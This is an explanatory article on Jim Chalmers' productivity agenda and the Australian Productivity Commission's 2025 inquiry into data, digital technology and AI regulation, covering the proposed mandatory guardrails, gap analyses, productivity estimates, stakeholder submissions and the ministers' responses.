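# Jim Chalmers' productivity agenda and the Productivity Commission's data and digital technology inquiry

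## The productivity agenda and the inquiry, 2023 to mid-2025

Jim Chalmers became Australia's Treasurer, the minister responsible for economic policy and the federal budget, when the Labor Party won office under Anthony Albanese in May 2022. In December 2024 he asked the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, for five inquiries into how Australia could raise its productivity. The inquiry into data and digital technology became a debate over how far the country should regulate artificial intelligence. The commission published a draft report in August 2025 and the final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), in December. The final report advised the government to work through existing law and treat AI-specific rules as a last resort.

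The Commission researches economic, social and environmental policy for the Australian Government. An Act of Parliament provides for its independence, and it takes public submissions and publishes its reports. It cannot make or change rules. The Treasurer can choose what it inquires into, and the government can ignore its recommendations.

Chalmers' own power over AI policy is limited too. His portfolio includes company, competition and consumer law, so he can act on AI where it touches those. When the inquiry began, his colleagues were responsible for most of the rest. In *Press conference on AI guardrails policy* (September 2024), Ed Husic, then industry and science minister, counted about a dozen laws through which different portfolios were already dealing with AI. The Attorney-General had copyright and sexual deepfakes, the communications minister had online harms, and the health and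 education ministers had their own reviews. Husic's department was drafting the general rules. Cabinet settles large questions, and any new Act needs a majority in Parliament. A Treasurer can argue for growth in that process and commission the analysis his colleagues will debate.

### What productivity measures

Productivity is output relative to inputs. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, which for a whole economy is GDP divided by total hours worked. Multifactor productivity is output per unit of combined labour and capital. Capital includes equipment, buildings and software.

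A bakery that makes 1,000 loaves in 100 hours of work produces 10 loaves an hour. If the owner installs 10% more equipment and output rises to 1,030 loaves in the same hours, labour productivity rises 3%. But if equipment accounts for about 30% of the bakery's costs, 10% more of it adds about 3% to total input, matching the rise in output, so multifactor productivity has not changed. If the owner then reorganises the night shift and gets 1,050 loaves from the same hours and equipment, labour productivity is 5% above its starting level and multifactor productivity is about 2% above.

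Chalmers calls this last kind of gain "working smarter". In *Treasurer eyes AI and private sector to boost Australia's productivity*, Garaca Djurdjevic (2025) reported that Chalmers told a Business Council of Australia event that working smarter had supplied more than half of the country's past productivity growth. Chalmers also said he saw "huge opportunities" for more in AI and the digital economy.

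Chalmers was concerned that growth of either kind had become scarce. Average annual labour productivity growth in the decade to 2020 was the lowest in 60 years, according to the Australian Treasury's *New PC inquiries on the five pillars of productivity* (2024), the release in which he announced the formal request. He added that the problem was two decades old, "not just two years". That dates most of it to before he took office, but the point is fair, since productivity growth has slowed across much of the developed world since the mid-2000s. Over the long run, real wages and living standards depend on productivity growth.

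Productivity growth has slowed partly because of what rich economies produce. The Productivity Commission's *5-year Productivity Inquiry* (2023) describes this problem, which economists call cost disease. Farming, mining and manufacturing became so productive that they needed a shrinking share of the country's effort, while services, where productivity is harder to raise, grew to 80% of the economy and 90% of the workforce. As slow-improving work makes up more of the economy, overall productivity grows more slowly. The commissioners concluded that policy should target these harder areas, and they named AI, along with data and digital technology, as a tool that might help most in services. They also noted that about 98% of Australian businesses never produce an innovation new to the world, and instead adopt and adapt what others invent. On this view, Australia can gain from AI without building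 leading models, provided ordinary firms adopt the technology.

### From the 2023 review to the five inquiries

Chalmers' predecessor in the previous government, Josh Frydenberg, commissioned that review in February 2022. The Commission delivered it to Chalmers a year later, with 71 recommendations under five "reform pillars". During 2023 the new government adopted five pillars of its own.

| The Commission's pillars, February 2023 | The government's pillars, as Chalmers listed them in December 2024 |
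|---|---|
| A more dynamic economy | A more dynamic and resilient economy |
| An adaptable workforce | A skilled and adaptable workforce |
| Data, digital technology and diffusion | Data and digital technology |
| Productivity in the non-market sector | Quality care, delivered more efficiently |
| Net zero at least cost | Cheaper, cleaner energy and the net zero transformation |

The resemblance is clear, though Chalmers credited a different source. In a speech to the National Press Club in mid-2025, he said that the government had agreed the pillars with national cabinet, the forum of the prime minister and the state and territory leaders, on the basis of the Intergenerational Report. The Treasury last issued that report, a long-range projection of the economy and the budget, in August 2023. The government also included the pillars in its first statement of expectations for the Commission,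 as How noted in *PC to deliver data and digital productivity report*.

The lists differ in small but significant ways. The government narrowed "non-market sector", which covers government services generally, including schools, to care. It also dropped "at least cost" from the climate pillar and "diffusion", the spread of existing ideas to ordinary firms, from the technology heading. Chalmers still listed slow diffusion among the causes of the slump when he wrote the terms of reference.

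Chalmers announced the new inquiries in a speech to Australian Business Economists late in 2024, alongside a $900 million fund to encourage competition reforms in the states and territories. The Commission received the formal request on 13 December. For each pillar, Chalmers wanted recommendations that governments could act on, covering the highest-priority reforms. He wanted their benefits measured where possible, whether as long-run effects on GDP, gains to households and their distribution, or better services. The Commission was to consult widely, publish interim reports in mid-2025, and deliver final reports within 12 months of the request, with advice on each reform's feasibility and risks. He also told it to take account of the direction of the government's existing reforms.

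The demand for numbers was hard to reconcile with the Commission's own view, stated in its 2023 foreword, that no policy "can mechanically lift productivity by a specified amount". Chalmers partly conceded this by asking for estimates that acknowledged how hard some benefits are to measure. The benefits of AI are especially hard to estimate because any figure depends on guesses about how quickly firms will adopt a technology that keeps changing.

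The terms of reference do not mention artificial intelligence. They refer to "technological and digital transformation" and leave the Commission to identify the priorities. It was therefore Stephen King and Julie Abramson, the commissioners in charge of the data and digital inquiry, who chose to put AI first. King had also signed the 2023 review.

In February 2025, before the federal election, Chalmers told the Business Council that the reports would arrive in the second half of the year "to inform whoever wins". Labor won in May with a large majority. Chalmers then called productivity his "primary focus" for the term in a speech at the Press Club, and announced a three-day economic reform roundtable in August for about 25 people in the cabinet room. He named the interim reports, due in the weeks before the roundtable, as a key input and said he would ask the Commission's chair, Danielle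 Wood, to brief the participants.

### Chalmers on technology and work

Chalmers had thought about automation well before he became treasurer. In September 2017, as Labor's shadow finance minister, he published *Changing Jobs: The Fair Go in the New Machine Age* with Mike Quigley. TelSoc's *New book by Mike Quigley and Jim Chalmers* (2017) describes Quigley as the founding chief executive of the National Broadband Network, the state-owned internet infrastructure company. The two men expected machines to take over many routine jobs, both mental and manual. According to the publisher's summary on Booktopia's *Changing Jobs* page, they argued that bursts of technology "need not result in bursts of inequality". In their view, Australia could have the technology and keep the "fair go", the national phrase for giving everyone a decent chance, if it prepared.

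In 2017 Chalmers was worried about who would lose. By February 2025 he was telling business leaders that the government's focus was "also on the huge gains on offer, not just the guardrails", as Garaca Djurdjevic reported. "Guardrails" was a specific reference, since it was the name of a colleague's policy. The change in emphasis may partly reflect his audience, because in 2017 he was an opposition frontbencher promoting a book and in 2025 he was a Treasurer addressing employers.

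### AI regulation when the inquiry began

Husic had been working on AI rules since mid-2023. After a first round of consultation, the government concluded in January 2024 that voluntary commitments from companies would not prevent harm in high-risk settings, and it appointed a temporary group of experts to advise on compulsory ones. It then released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard and a proposal for mandatory guardrails, both of which Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation* dates to 5 September 2024. Businesses could use the standard immediately, and the government wrote it to match the guardrails closely so that firms could prepare for them, since they were meant to become law later.

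The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), proposed ten requirements for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. They would have to:

1. set up and publish a process that makes clear who is accountable for compliance
2. run a risk management process
3. protect their systems and keep track of the quality and origin of their data
4. test models before release and monitor them afterwards
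5. make sure that a person can oversee the system and step in
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them, talks to them or generates content
7. give people affected a way to challenge the outcome
8. share information about data, models and risks with others in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. carry out an assessment to certify that they comply.

Whether a use counted as high-risk would depend on how severely and widely it might affect human rights, health and safety, people's legal position, groups of people, and the wider economy, society and environment. Software that screens job applicants would qualify because it can discriminate against people and shut them out of work, while software that fills in payroll forms from timesheets probably would not.

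General-purpose models do not fit this test because nobody can list all their uses in advance. The department therefore proposed to apply the guardrails to all of them. It raised a threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations, only as a question for consultation. Developers training the largest models with potentially dangerous capabilities would also have had to disclose those training runs to the government.

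The Department of Industry, Science and Resources argued that existing law tends to act too late and on the wrong party. Many Australian statutes bind the business that uses an AI system but not the developer, even though the business may have no way of inspecting the model inside it. Regulators often step in only after someone has suffered harm, and their powers and penalties vary by sector. The department wanted duties that applied before release and fell on whoever could best control the risk. It cited the Commission's 2023 review in support of a risk-based approach, but the Commission opposed the guardrails in August 2025.

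Husic also made an economic case for rules, arguing that public distrust was slowing adoption and that regulation would speed it up. Husic (2024), in *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, said that wider use of the technology depended on building trust in it. At the press conference he cited survey work in which less than half of the public thought that the benefits of AI outweighed its risks. That is decent evidence of distrust, but it does not establish that an AI law would overcome it, or that the added trust would be worth more to firms than the paperwork would cost them. Husic and his critics both wanted more adoption but disagreed about whether regulation would help or hinder it.

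The proposal left open how to make the guardrails law. Parliament could add them to existing statutes sector by sector, pass a framework law with common definitions and leave enforcement to existing regulators, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy with its own enforcement powers. Husic favoured a standalone act, according to ABC News (2026). He said in January 2025 that the government was in "the final stages", but it then paused the plan as the new Trump administration moved away from AI regulation (Riley, *Husic’s AI regulatory plans upended by freewheeling Trump*). In May, after the election, Husic lost his ministry in a factional deal within the Labor Party.

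Husic made his case in public the following month, at a summit run by the *Australian Financial Review*. Information Age's *Ayres urges Australia to lean in to AI* quotes him calling existing rules a "Swiss cheese landscape". He said an umbrella act would push companies to think about risks ahead of time and give them some certainty. Without one, he worried, "we'll be making it up as we go along". He doubted that an act would come in that term of Parliament. He also blamed Treasury "hard heads" for limiting Australia's technology development, according to InnovationAus' *Treasury hard heads holding back tech sector*. Treasury was Chalmers' department, and a later newspaper report, *Division in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Halt AI Legislation*, describes the two men sparring in cabinet while Husic was a minister.

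At the same summit, Husic's successor, Tim Ayres, urged Australia to "lean in" to AI. He promised to give workers more say in how employers introduce it and to "regulate where we must", which committed him to very little. In mid-2025, when the Commission was about to publish its draft, the guardrails were still an official proposal, with no bill and no date. The government dropped them before the end of the year.

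## The August 2025 interim report: existing law first

The Productivity Commission released its interim report on data and digital technology on 5 August 2025, ahead of Chalmers' roundtable. The government was still preparing to regulate AI, possibly through a dedicated AI Act, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. Commissioners King and Abramson advised the government to stop and first find out what existing law covered.

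The Productivity Commission's interim report made three draft recommendations on AI. Draft recommendation 1.1 was that the government "continue, complete, publish and act on" the gap analyses already under way, which are reviews of whether existing rules cover the added risk of harm from AI, and begin the missing ones immediately. The Commission said any new rules should be "proportionate, risk-based, outcomes-based and technology-neutral where possible". Draft recommendation 1.2 was to introduce AI-specific regulation only as a "last resort", for uses where existing frameworks "cannot be sufficiently adapted to handle the issue" and technology-neutral rules "are not feasible". Draft recommendation 1.3 was to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until the reviews were complete.

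The Commission was vague about how long the pause would last. Under the recommendation, it would last only until agencies had completed their reviews, but the heading over that part of the chapter read "complete and implemented", which would add the time needed to amend each law. The Commission set no deadline for completing the reviews or amending the laws, and did not fully list the reviews that counted.

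### How a gap analysis works

The Productivity Commission argued that few of AI's risks are wholly new. People forged images and manipulated public opinion long before they had AI, which mostly makes such things cheaper and lets people do them on a larger scale. A regulator should therefore look only at the risk that AI adds, and work through these questions in order:

1. How do people use AI in this field, or how will they use it soon?
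2. Does that use raise the risk of serious harm above what would happen without AI?
3. Who is in a position to influence the risk?
4. Do existing rules cover the added risk, perhaps with clearer guidance or better enforcement?
5. If they do not, would amending them be enough?
6. If not, could a new technology-neutral law do the job?
7. If that is not feasible either, what AI-specific rule would work?

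The Commission's model case is sexual deepfakes. Convincing fakes were uncommon when they were difficult and expensive to make, but AI made them cheap and they spread online. In 2024 Parliament amended the Criminal Code to ban sharing sexual images without consent, whether real or fake. The offence targets the harm and applies however the image was made, so no AI-specific law was necessary. However, it applies to the person who shares an image and puts no duty on the company whose software produced it.

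In the final report, the Productivity Commission used hiring to explain its preference for technology-neutral law. A general ban on discriminating against job applicants applies whatever tool the employer uses, whereas a ban that applied only when employers use AI would leave a loophole for other software and give employers a reason to avoid AI even where the old method was just as biased. The Commission gave car design rules as an exception. Australia requires car models to meet these rules before anyone can import them, because it judged that general law would not be enough to protect people from defective vehicles.

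A classification of the gaps that agencies might find also appears only in the final report. It has four kinds:

- AI creates a new harm or makes a rare one common, as with deepfakes. The Commission would try a technology-neutral law first.
- A law covers the harm but may not apply when someone uses AI. Parliament should make clear that it does.
- A law covers the harm and applies to AI, but AI makes the harm much more likely, as it may with fraud. Governments should first try stronger enforcement or higher penalties.
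- A law covers the harm, but AI makes it harder to establish who is liable. Here the Commission thought that the remedy would depend on the case.

The word "manufacturer" is an example of the second kind. Consumer law and medical device law both place duties on the manufacturer of a product, but one company may train an AI model, another adapt it and a third sell the result. Treasury's review of consumer law found that the definition might need amending to clarify each business's duties to the customer. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, found a similar problem in its own Act. Treasury had not published its review by August, so the interim report could not use it.

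The Commission recommended the TGA's review as a template for other agencies. The review is thorough, but its method could be slow. It examined a single Act, left many findings for further review, and proposed more consultation through 2025 and 2026. The Commission wanted such reviews across most areas of civil and criminal law.

### The $116 billion estimate

The Productivity Commission was wary of new rules partly because it expected large productivity gains from AI. It thought AI would probably raise multifactor productivity by more than 2.3% over ten years. To reach that figure, it took a pessimistic estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu and changed two of his assumptions. Both calculations multiply the share of the economy that AI affects by the average productivity gain within that share.

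| Step | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could help with | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those that are profitable to automate | 23% | 70% |
| Share of the economy affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in that share | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Multifactor productivity gain over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Acemoglu's 23% came from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) that used 2022 computing prices and assumed each firm would build its own system. The Commission instead assumed that half of adoption would involve custom systems, with 50% of tasks profitable as computing became cheaper. The other half would involve ready-made products, with 90% of tasks profitable, giving an average of 70%.

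The Commission's other change was to count savings in capital as well as labour. Both estimates start from a 21.5% saving in labour on the affected tasks, based on workplace studies. Acemoglu multiplied this by labour's share of income because he assumed that AI saves workers' time but not equipment. The Commission pointed out that a programmer who works faster also gets more out of a laptop and an office. It assumed that half of AI uses would save both labour and capital, giving the full 21.5% saving, and that the other half would save only labour, giving 53% of that, or 11.4%. The average saving is about 16.4%.

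So 20% × 70% = 14%, and 14% × 16.4% = 2.3%. The last step converts this into labour productivity by dividing it by labour's 53% share of income, which gives about 4.3%. This accounts for firms tending to invest more as they become more productive, which gives each worker more capital. Applied to Australia's GDP of $2.67 trillion in 2023–24, that is $116 billion, or roughly $4,300 a person. It is the extra output in a single year once the whole gain has arrived, not a total over the decade.

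The weakest assumption is the 70%. If the Commission had kept Acemoglu's 23% and changed only the size of the gain, its answer would have been under 0.8%. The even split between custom and ready-made systems is a guess, and the 90% is based on a finding about a single system rolled out across the United States. The calculation also assumes that within ten years firms will automate every task they can automate profitably, but the Commission reported in December that Australian businesses seemed to be taking up AI more slowly than those overseas. The even split between uses that save capital and uses that do not is also a guess.

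Other choices push the figure down. Most of the studies behind the 21.5% tested earlier AI models, and the calculation leaves out new products and faster scientific research. These choices probably matter more than the guesses, given how much the models have improved, so 2.3% is more likely too low than too high. Estimates in the studies the Commission reviewed ranged from Acemoglu's 0.5% to 13%, the top of a range that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated by comparing AI with past technological revolutions.

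More fundamentally, the $116 billion estimate does not include the effects of regulation. It is a forecast of what AI might add to the economy, so it cannot show whether mandatory guardrails would have reduced that gain, or by how much. The Commission acknowledged that it had "not been able to directly estimate" the effects of its own AI reforms.

### The case against mandatory guardrails

The Productivity Commission approved of the guardrails as voluntary guidance, especially for small businesses with no risk procedures of their own. It gave two reasons in August for not making them compulsory and added a third in December.

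The Commission's main concern was duplication. The guardrails would have applied to every high-risk use of AI, including uses that existing law already controlled or that a technology-neutral law could control. The TGA had found close parallels to all ten guardrails in its medical device rules, so a company selling an AI-based device would have had to prove the same things twice, with no improvement in safety. This is a strong objection to a blanket law, though exempting sectors with equivalent rules would answer much of it.

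The Commission also objected to treating powerful general-purpose models as high-risk by default, because this could cover everyday chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. It reported the industry department's argument about unforeseeable uses without rebutting it.

In its final report, the Productivity Commission added the objection that the guardrails regulate processes, such as testing and record-keeping, and so "do not directly prevent harm". This fits poorly with its praise for medical device law, which also regulates processes if it already contains close parallels to all ten guardrails. Governments often regulate processes where the harm would be serious and hard to undo.

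The Productivity Commission used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, as evidence that regulation can deter innovation. It cited studies finding that, relative to the United States, European firms cut data storage by 26% and venture investment in technology fell by 24%. Another study found that the law halved the number of new apps entering the global market. In one survey, firms with at least 5,000 employees had spent more than US$3 million on average to comply.

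The Commission acknowledged the limits of these studies. Most cover a short period, and firms may since have adapted. Some of the effects may reflect changes in market concentration. The GDPR also affected many American firms, so comparisons with the United States may understate its cost. The bigger difficulty is that the GDPR governs personal data across the whole economy, while the guardrails would have covered high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The studies are good evidence that a broad digital law can be expensive, but they provide little evidence of what the guardrails would have cost.

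The rest of the evidence came from business submissions. The Australian Information Industry Association described a "wait-and-see" effect on investment while the rules remained unsettled. MYOB, an accounting software company, wanted to know what was happening to the guardrails, when they might be introduced and who would bear the legal risk. Montu, a healthcare company, feared overreach but added that a lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". These businesses were complaining at least as much about not knowing the rules as about the rules themselves, and a pause with no end date would have left them uncertain. The Commission thought the government could reduce the uncertainty by stating a strong preference for existing and technology-neutral law. It also acknowledged that it was hard to know how much these concerns had reduced investment.

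### The submissions and the Commission's replies

Business groups welcomed the advice while artists and unions raised concerns, according to The Daily Aus' *Report advises against strict AI rules in Australia*. The Productivity Commission then received more than 700 submissions, and listed the Business Council, the Tech Council, Amazon and National Australia Bank among those that favoured delaying mandatory rules. ADMA, the marketing industry's association, found the three draft recommendations largely in line with its earlier advice. The Law Council supported the gap analyses but had reservations about the pause.

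Gradient Institute, a nonprofit research group, made the most fundamental criticism in *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025). It noted that the advice in the draft recommendations would stay the same if "AI" were replaced with some other new technology, such as a new form of transport. Gradient Institute thought this was fine for older kinds of AI, such as credit scoring, but not for the most advanced general-purpose models. Nobody can predict how fast these models' abilities will grow. People use them for tasks that nobody anticipated, so reviewing one use at a time will miss some risks. Even their developers understand little about how they work inside, so it is hard to see how an ordinary regulator could assess them.

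Gradient Institute wanted a national body to research and measure what advanced AI can do, so that governments could act quickly when they had to. It was not necessarily asking for broad mandatory rules straight away. The Productivity Commission came closest to answering this in the final report's passage on the government's new AI Safety Institute, which it expected to test new systems and help regulators with their gap analyses. That meets much of the practical request, but the Commission did not change its method. Agencies would still assess the added risk "in a specific use-case", and it is hard to say which of them would review a danger like loss of control. The Commission listed that among AI's possible harms but assigned it to nobody. Its example of car design rules shows that it accepts checks before release where general law is too weak, but it did not consider whether general law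 might also be too weak for advanced models.

In *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, written for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) accepted the gap analyses but disputed the order of work. They argued that searching the whole of Australian law was too big a task and unnecessary. They wanted a quick review of the areas of greatest risk, alongside work on the guardrails. The guardrails would become a framework law, with default definitions and rules that other Acts could depart from.

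The Productivity Commission replied that guardrails designed before the reviews were finished could not have made clear how they fitted with other law. That is a fair criticism of the 2024 proposal, but a much weaker one of what Davis and colleagues had suggested. A government can use the reviews' findings while drafting a bill, and a default rule that gives way to other Acts is one way to avoid duplication.

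Davis and colleagues also objected that the Commission had estimated AI's benefits but not its harms. They noted that scams cost Australians over $2 billion in 2024 and suggested that AI might be adding about $500 million a year. That figure is rough because it attributes the whole of a roughly 25% rise in losses to AI. They also mistook the projected $116 billion gain for a ten-year total, which makes the harm look larger by comparison than it is. Their other main example was Robodebt, an automated welfare debt scheme that the government expected to save $1.7 billion and that led to $2.4 billion in payouts. They acknowledged that it was not an AI system. These amounts are far smaller than the projected gains, but it was reasonable to ask for a costing, and the Commission's December modelling still included no estimate of harms.

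ADM+S, a national research centre on automated decision-making, told the Productivity Commission that the complexity and opacity of AI systems make it "extremely difficult" to apply any existing law to them. Someone unfairly rejected by an algorithm may have a good discrimination claim but be unable to prove what the system did, or which company in the supply chain caused it. On this view, existing law needs the support of an overarching AI law to work.

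The Commission answered that this was "not true for all laws". It thought the proposed guardrails were too rigid, because they were unnecessary where liability was already clear and insufficient to settle it in other cases. It wanted gap analyses to identify which laws needed changes. Reviewing each law separately is the right way to decide who should be liable, because the answer may well differ between a hospital and a bank. The approach is less convincing for evidence. A claimant or regulator in almost any field will need records of how a system was tested and what it did, and several of the guardrails would have created such records. Separate reviews could find the same lack of records in one law after another.

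*Submission to Productivity Commission Pillar 3*, by Sheard, Suzor and colleagues, argued that the interim report passed over gaps that regulators, departments and law reform bodies had already identified after long consultations. It also argued that the report misdescribed developments abroad. In August the Commission found no international consensus on how to regulate AI and called technology-specific regulation "still rare". In December it repeated the finding on consensus, citing figures for the OECD, a group of richer countries. Jurisdictions with broad AI laws made up 35% of the group's GDP and those with narrow ones another 16%, so such laws were not rare among these countries.

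The union movement's peak body, the media and hospitality unions, child protection groups and AI safety groups such as Good Ancestors also objected to the Commission's approach to the guardrails. Many objectors argued that AI was developing too fast for Australia to go without a dedicated law. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* warned that delay could expose people to significant harm. The Productivity Commission replied that gap analyses were themselves a form of protection, and that applying existing law properly was urgent. Hardly anyone had disputed this, and it did not settle what would protect people in the meantime. The critics' case also had a weakness, because the guardrails had no bill and no date, so pausing them would not have removed any protection Australians already had.

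Unions also doubted that workers would share in the gains. The media union MEAA, in its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025), called the assumption that higher productivity "trickles down" to real wages "increasingly tenuous". Chalmers had asked the Commission to show how benefits would be distributed where possible, but for AI it gave only a national total and an average per person. The Commission noted that awards and enterprise agreements already require employers to consult staff about major changes. Unions said this was too weak for AI, while employers said it was enough. The Commission recorded the disagreement in its final report but did not settle it.

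## How Chalmers responded

Chalmers set out his position on AI in *Australia shouldn't fear the AI revolution* (2025), an opinion piece published in The Guardian on 3 August, two days before the Commission released its interim report. The piece begins with the book he and Quigley published in 2017. He argued that AI would transform the whole economy, and that governments had to make Australians "beneficiaries, not victims" of the change.

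Chalmers expected AI to raise output in two ways. It makes information cheaper to process, which can open up markets. He cited eBay's translation tools, which increased cross-border sales by as much as moving buyers and sellers 26% closer together would have done. It also makes analysis cheaper, which should cut the cost of research, make more projects worth funding and create demand for skilled people. He did not commit himself to a figure. The estimates he quoted ran from a 0.7% productivity gain over a decade, by Acemoglu, to private forecasts up to 30 times higher. (The 0.5% that the Commission started from is Acemoglu's lower figure, which allows for tasks that AI finds harder.)

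Chalmers also listed risks, including fraud, disinformation, cheap surveillance, biased algorithms and pressure on energy and water. He then named five next steps, none of them a new law: build confidence in AI so that firms adopt it faster, train workers, attract investment in data centres, promote competition and local capability, and improve public services. His list of work already under way included the Voluntary AI Safety Standard but left out the mandatory guardrails.

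### What he endorsed and what he left open

Reporters questioned Chalmers about the interim report on the morning of 6 August, before he met investors with about $3 trillion to discuss AI infrastructure and other topics. In Treasury's transcript, *Press conference, Canberra* (2025), he welcomed the report, called its "broad directions" largely consistent with his article, and repeated that Australia should treat AI as "an enabler, not an enemy".

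Chalmers did not accept any of the draft recommendations. When a reporter asked him to commit to the gap analysis, he replied that he was "not in the business of ticking and flicking specific recommendations". He said the reports were drafts and the final versions were due late in the year. He gave a similar answer about the Commission's proposed cash flow tax on companies, so he was not singling out AI. But a new tax would have been a large political decision, whereas several of the gap analyses were already under way, including one in his own department, and he could easily have promised to finish those.

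That evening Sarah Ferguson, presenter of the ABC's current affairs programme *7.30*, asked whether the government had completely dropped the idea of a separate AI act. In Treasury's *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, 7.30, ABC* (2025), Chalmers said the government was still working through it. He said the choice between one act and several existing ones was important, but the nature of the regulation mattered more. He declined to say that Husic, who still wanted a single act, was wrong.

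Chalmers had a point, since choosing between a single act and amendments to existing acts doesn't determine how strict the rules are. But the choice does affect whom the rules can reach. A single act could place duties on AI developers across the economy. Many existing acts bind only the business using the system, so a government relying on them would have to extend them one at a time.

### The middle path

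Chalmers called his approach a "middle path" between people who would let AI "rip" and those who wanted to turn back the clock or, as he put it on 6 August, pull the doona (a quilt) over their heads. He had already used the phrase "middle path" in a television interview on 31 July (Treasury 2025), so it was not a response to the interim report.

Hardly anyone in the Australian debate held either view. Husic wanted guardrails for high-risk uses and general-purpose models, unions wanted a say in how employers introduced AI, and most business groups wanted the government to enforce existing laws. All of them could claim to hold a middle position, and some did. In Accounting Times' *‘Tech bros get all the benefits’* (2025), Bran Black of the Business Council called the Commission's advice a "sensible middle ground approach", while Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU)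 said it would turn the country into "a mini version of the United States".

Chalmers also said there should be as much regulation as necessary to protect people, and as little as possible so as to encourage innovation. Under this formula, if two rules protect people equally well, the government should choose the one that costs firms less. That counts against the duplicate checks on medical devices that the Commission had objected to.

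Chalmers' formula does not define how much protection is necessary, so it cannot settle cases in which more protection means giving up some other benefit. Husic and the Commission could both have accepted it and still disagreed about the guardrails. Ferguson raised one such case with Chalmers. Family doctors were using AI to record consultations, and the AI company kept the recordings for seven days. Ferguson asked whether Chalmers would want that for his own medical conversations. Chalmers said that he had not thought about it, that patients needed protection and that there were "thousands of questions like this". Deleting the recordings immediately would be best for privacy, but keeping them for a week might let a doctor check a doubtful note. To choose between these options, a government would need to know how often recordings leak and how often notes are wrong, and then decide how much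 risk patients should bear.

### Jobs and the union veto

A reporter asked Chalmers whether he was comfortable with job losses in exchange for higher productivity. He answered that technological change "typically creates more opportunities than it discards", and that the government's task was to give people the skills to adapt. In his article he had cited one study that found more than half of the uses of language models involved a person working back and forth with the model, and another that found models often automated only some of the tasks in a job. He acknowledged that workers in middle-skilled jobs had the most at stake, and that unemployment could rise for a time if training fell behind.

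Those studies described the chatbots of the time, so they are weak evidence about systems that can finish long pieces of work alone. Chalmers wrote about such systems a year later in *Australia can be big winner from AI revolution* (The Australian Financial Review, 2026). He described models that solve "complex problems with hundreds of steps" and said that AI's economic impact could be "profoundly different" from that of earlier technologies. That possibility weakens his argument from history, although he remained optimistic.

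The ACTU's *Unions seizing the opportunities of AI and protecting the fair go* called for employers to be required to consult staff before introducing new AI. It also called for agreements covering job security, retraining, privacy and openness about how employers use the technology. Ferguson suggested to Chalmers that this was an "effective veto". He said "we need to be realistic about it" but that he would always err on the side of workers having a say. When she pressed him, he said workers should have a voice, "however you describe it".

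Chalmers therefore neither accepted nor rejected a veto, though a voice is clearly less than a veto. The unions' plan would amount to a veto if employers could not go ahead after talks failed. Otherwise, it would be a stronger form of the consultation that awards and enterprise agreements already require for major changes.

### Ayres, Leigh and the charge of mixed messages

Tim Ayres, the industry minister, also put the economic opportunity first. Soon after he took the job, he said in *Interview with Sally Sara, Radio National Breakfast* (Minister for Industry and Innovation) that "there may be a requirement to change our laws". He gave equal attention to strengthening regulators' ability to deal with harms such as scams, and would not guarantee an AI act in that term. By August he was saying that regulation had to be "careful" and "precise", according to *Senator Tim Ayres promises 'resilience'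 as Australia shapes AI path* (Watson, 2025).

Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister for productivity in Chalmers' portfolio, was the most inclined to rely on existing law. When he released the review of consumer law in October, he said it had identified "only minor tweaks" (Treasury, 2025). But in a September speech to the unions' AI symposium, he said unions had to help shape the AI age, and he praised the ACTU for arguing that workers should be partners in decisions about AI (Treasury, 2025).

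The opposition accused the government of sending mixed messages. Andrew Bragg, the shadow productivity minister, said Labor had "more positions than you can poke a stick at" (The Guardian, *Labor under pressure on plans to regulate AI*, 2025). He wanted no new laws and thought ministers should first ask regulators how well they were enforcing the existing ones.

Bragg exaggerated the differences. Chalmers, Ayres and Leigh differed mostly in emphasis, and Husic, the one clear dissenter Bragg could point to, was no longer a minister. But businesses had good reason to be confused, because ministers were neither defending the guardrails nor withdrawing them. On 20 August, Startup Daily's *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025) described reports that the government was moving to drop dedicated legislation and that Labor's parliamentary party had split over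 it.

### The copyright dispute

Chalmers gave his firmest answer on copyright. Developers copy large amounts of text, images and music to train AI models, and in Australia they need the copyright holder's permission. A text and data mining exception would let them copy these works without a licence.

Scott Farquhar, co-founder of the software company Atlassian and chair of the Tech Council, argued for a change to copyright law in a speech on 30 July, published as *Tech Council boss Scott Farquhar on Australia’s AI future and techno optimism* (2025). He said Australia was an outlier because the United States has a broad "fair use" defence and Europe has text and data mining exceptions. Developers trained their models elsewhere, he argued, so Australia lost the investment and its copyright holders were no better off. He thought changing the law could attract "billions of dollars of foreign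 investment".

Farquhar added a moral argument on *7.30* two weeks later. He said he would object if someone used his intellectual property to compete with him directly, but not if they used all the world's software to help people write better software. The Guardian's *Scott Farquhar thinks Australia should let AI train for free* (2025) replied that American law was unsettled. Courts there also consider harm to the market for the original work, and an AI model can do this without reproducing any particular work, for instance by flooding the market with similar ones.

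In its interim report, the Commission asked for feedback on how an exception would affect the AI market, the creative sector and productivity, as Information Age reported, but did not recommend one. In response, the ACTU accused the Commission of opening the door to "rampant theft" of creative work, according to The Guardian.

Chalmers sided with the artists. He told Ferguson that the government had no plans "to change or weaken" copyright, and that the opportunity in data centres did not necessarily depend on Farquhar's proposal. The Productivity Commission later gave some support to the second point. It noted that electricity costs and skilled labour also affect where companies train models, and that nobody had modelled how changing copyright law would affect AI training in Australia. A study for the United Kingdom had estimated that a commercial exception would add £0.8 billion to £1.8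 billion of investment, which the Commission considered very modest for an economy of that size.

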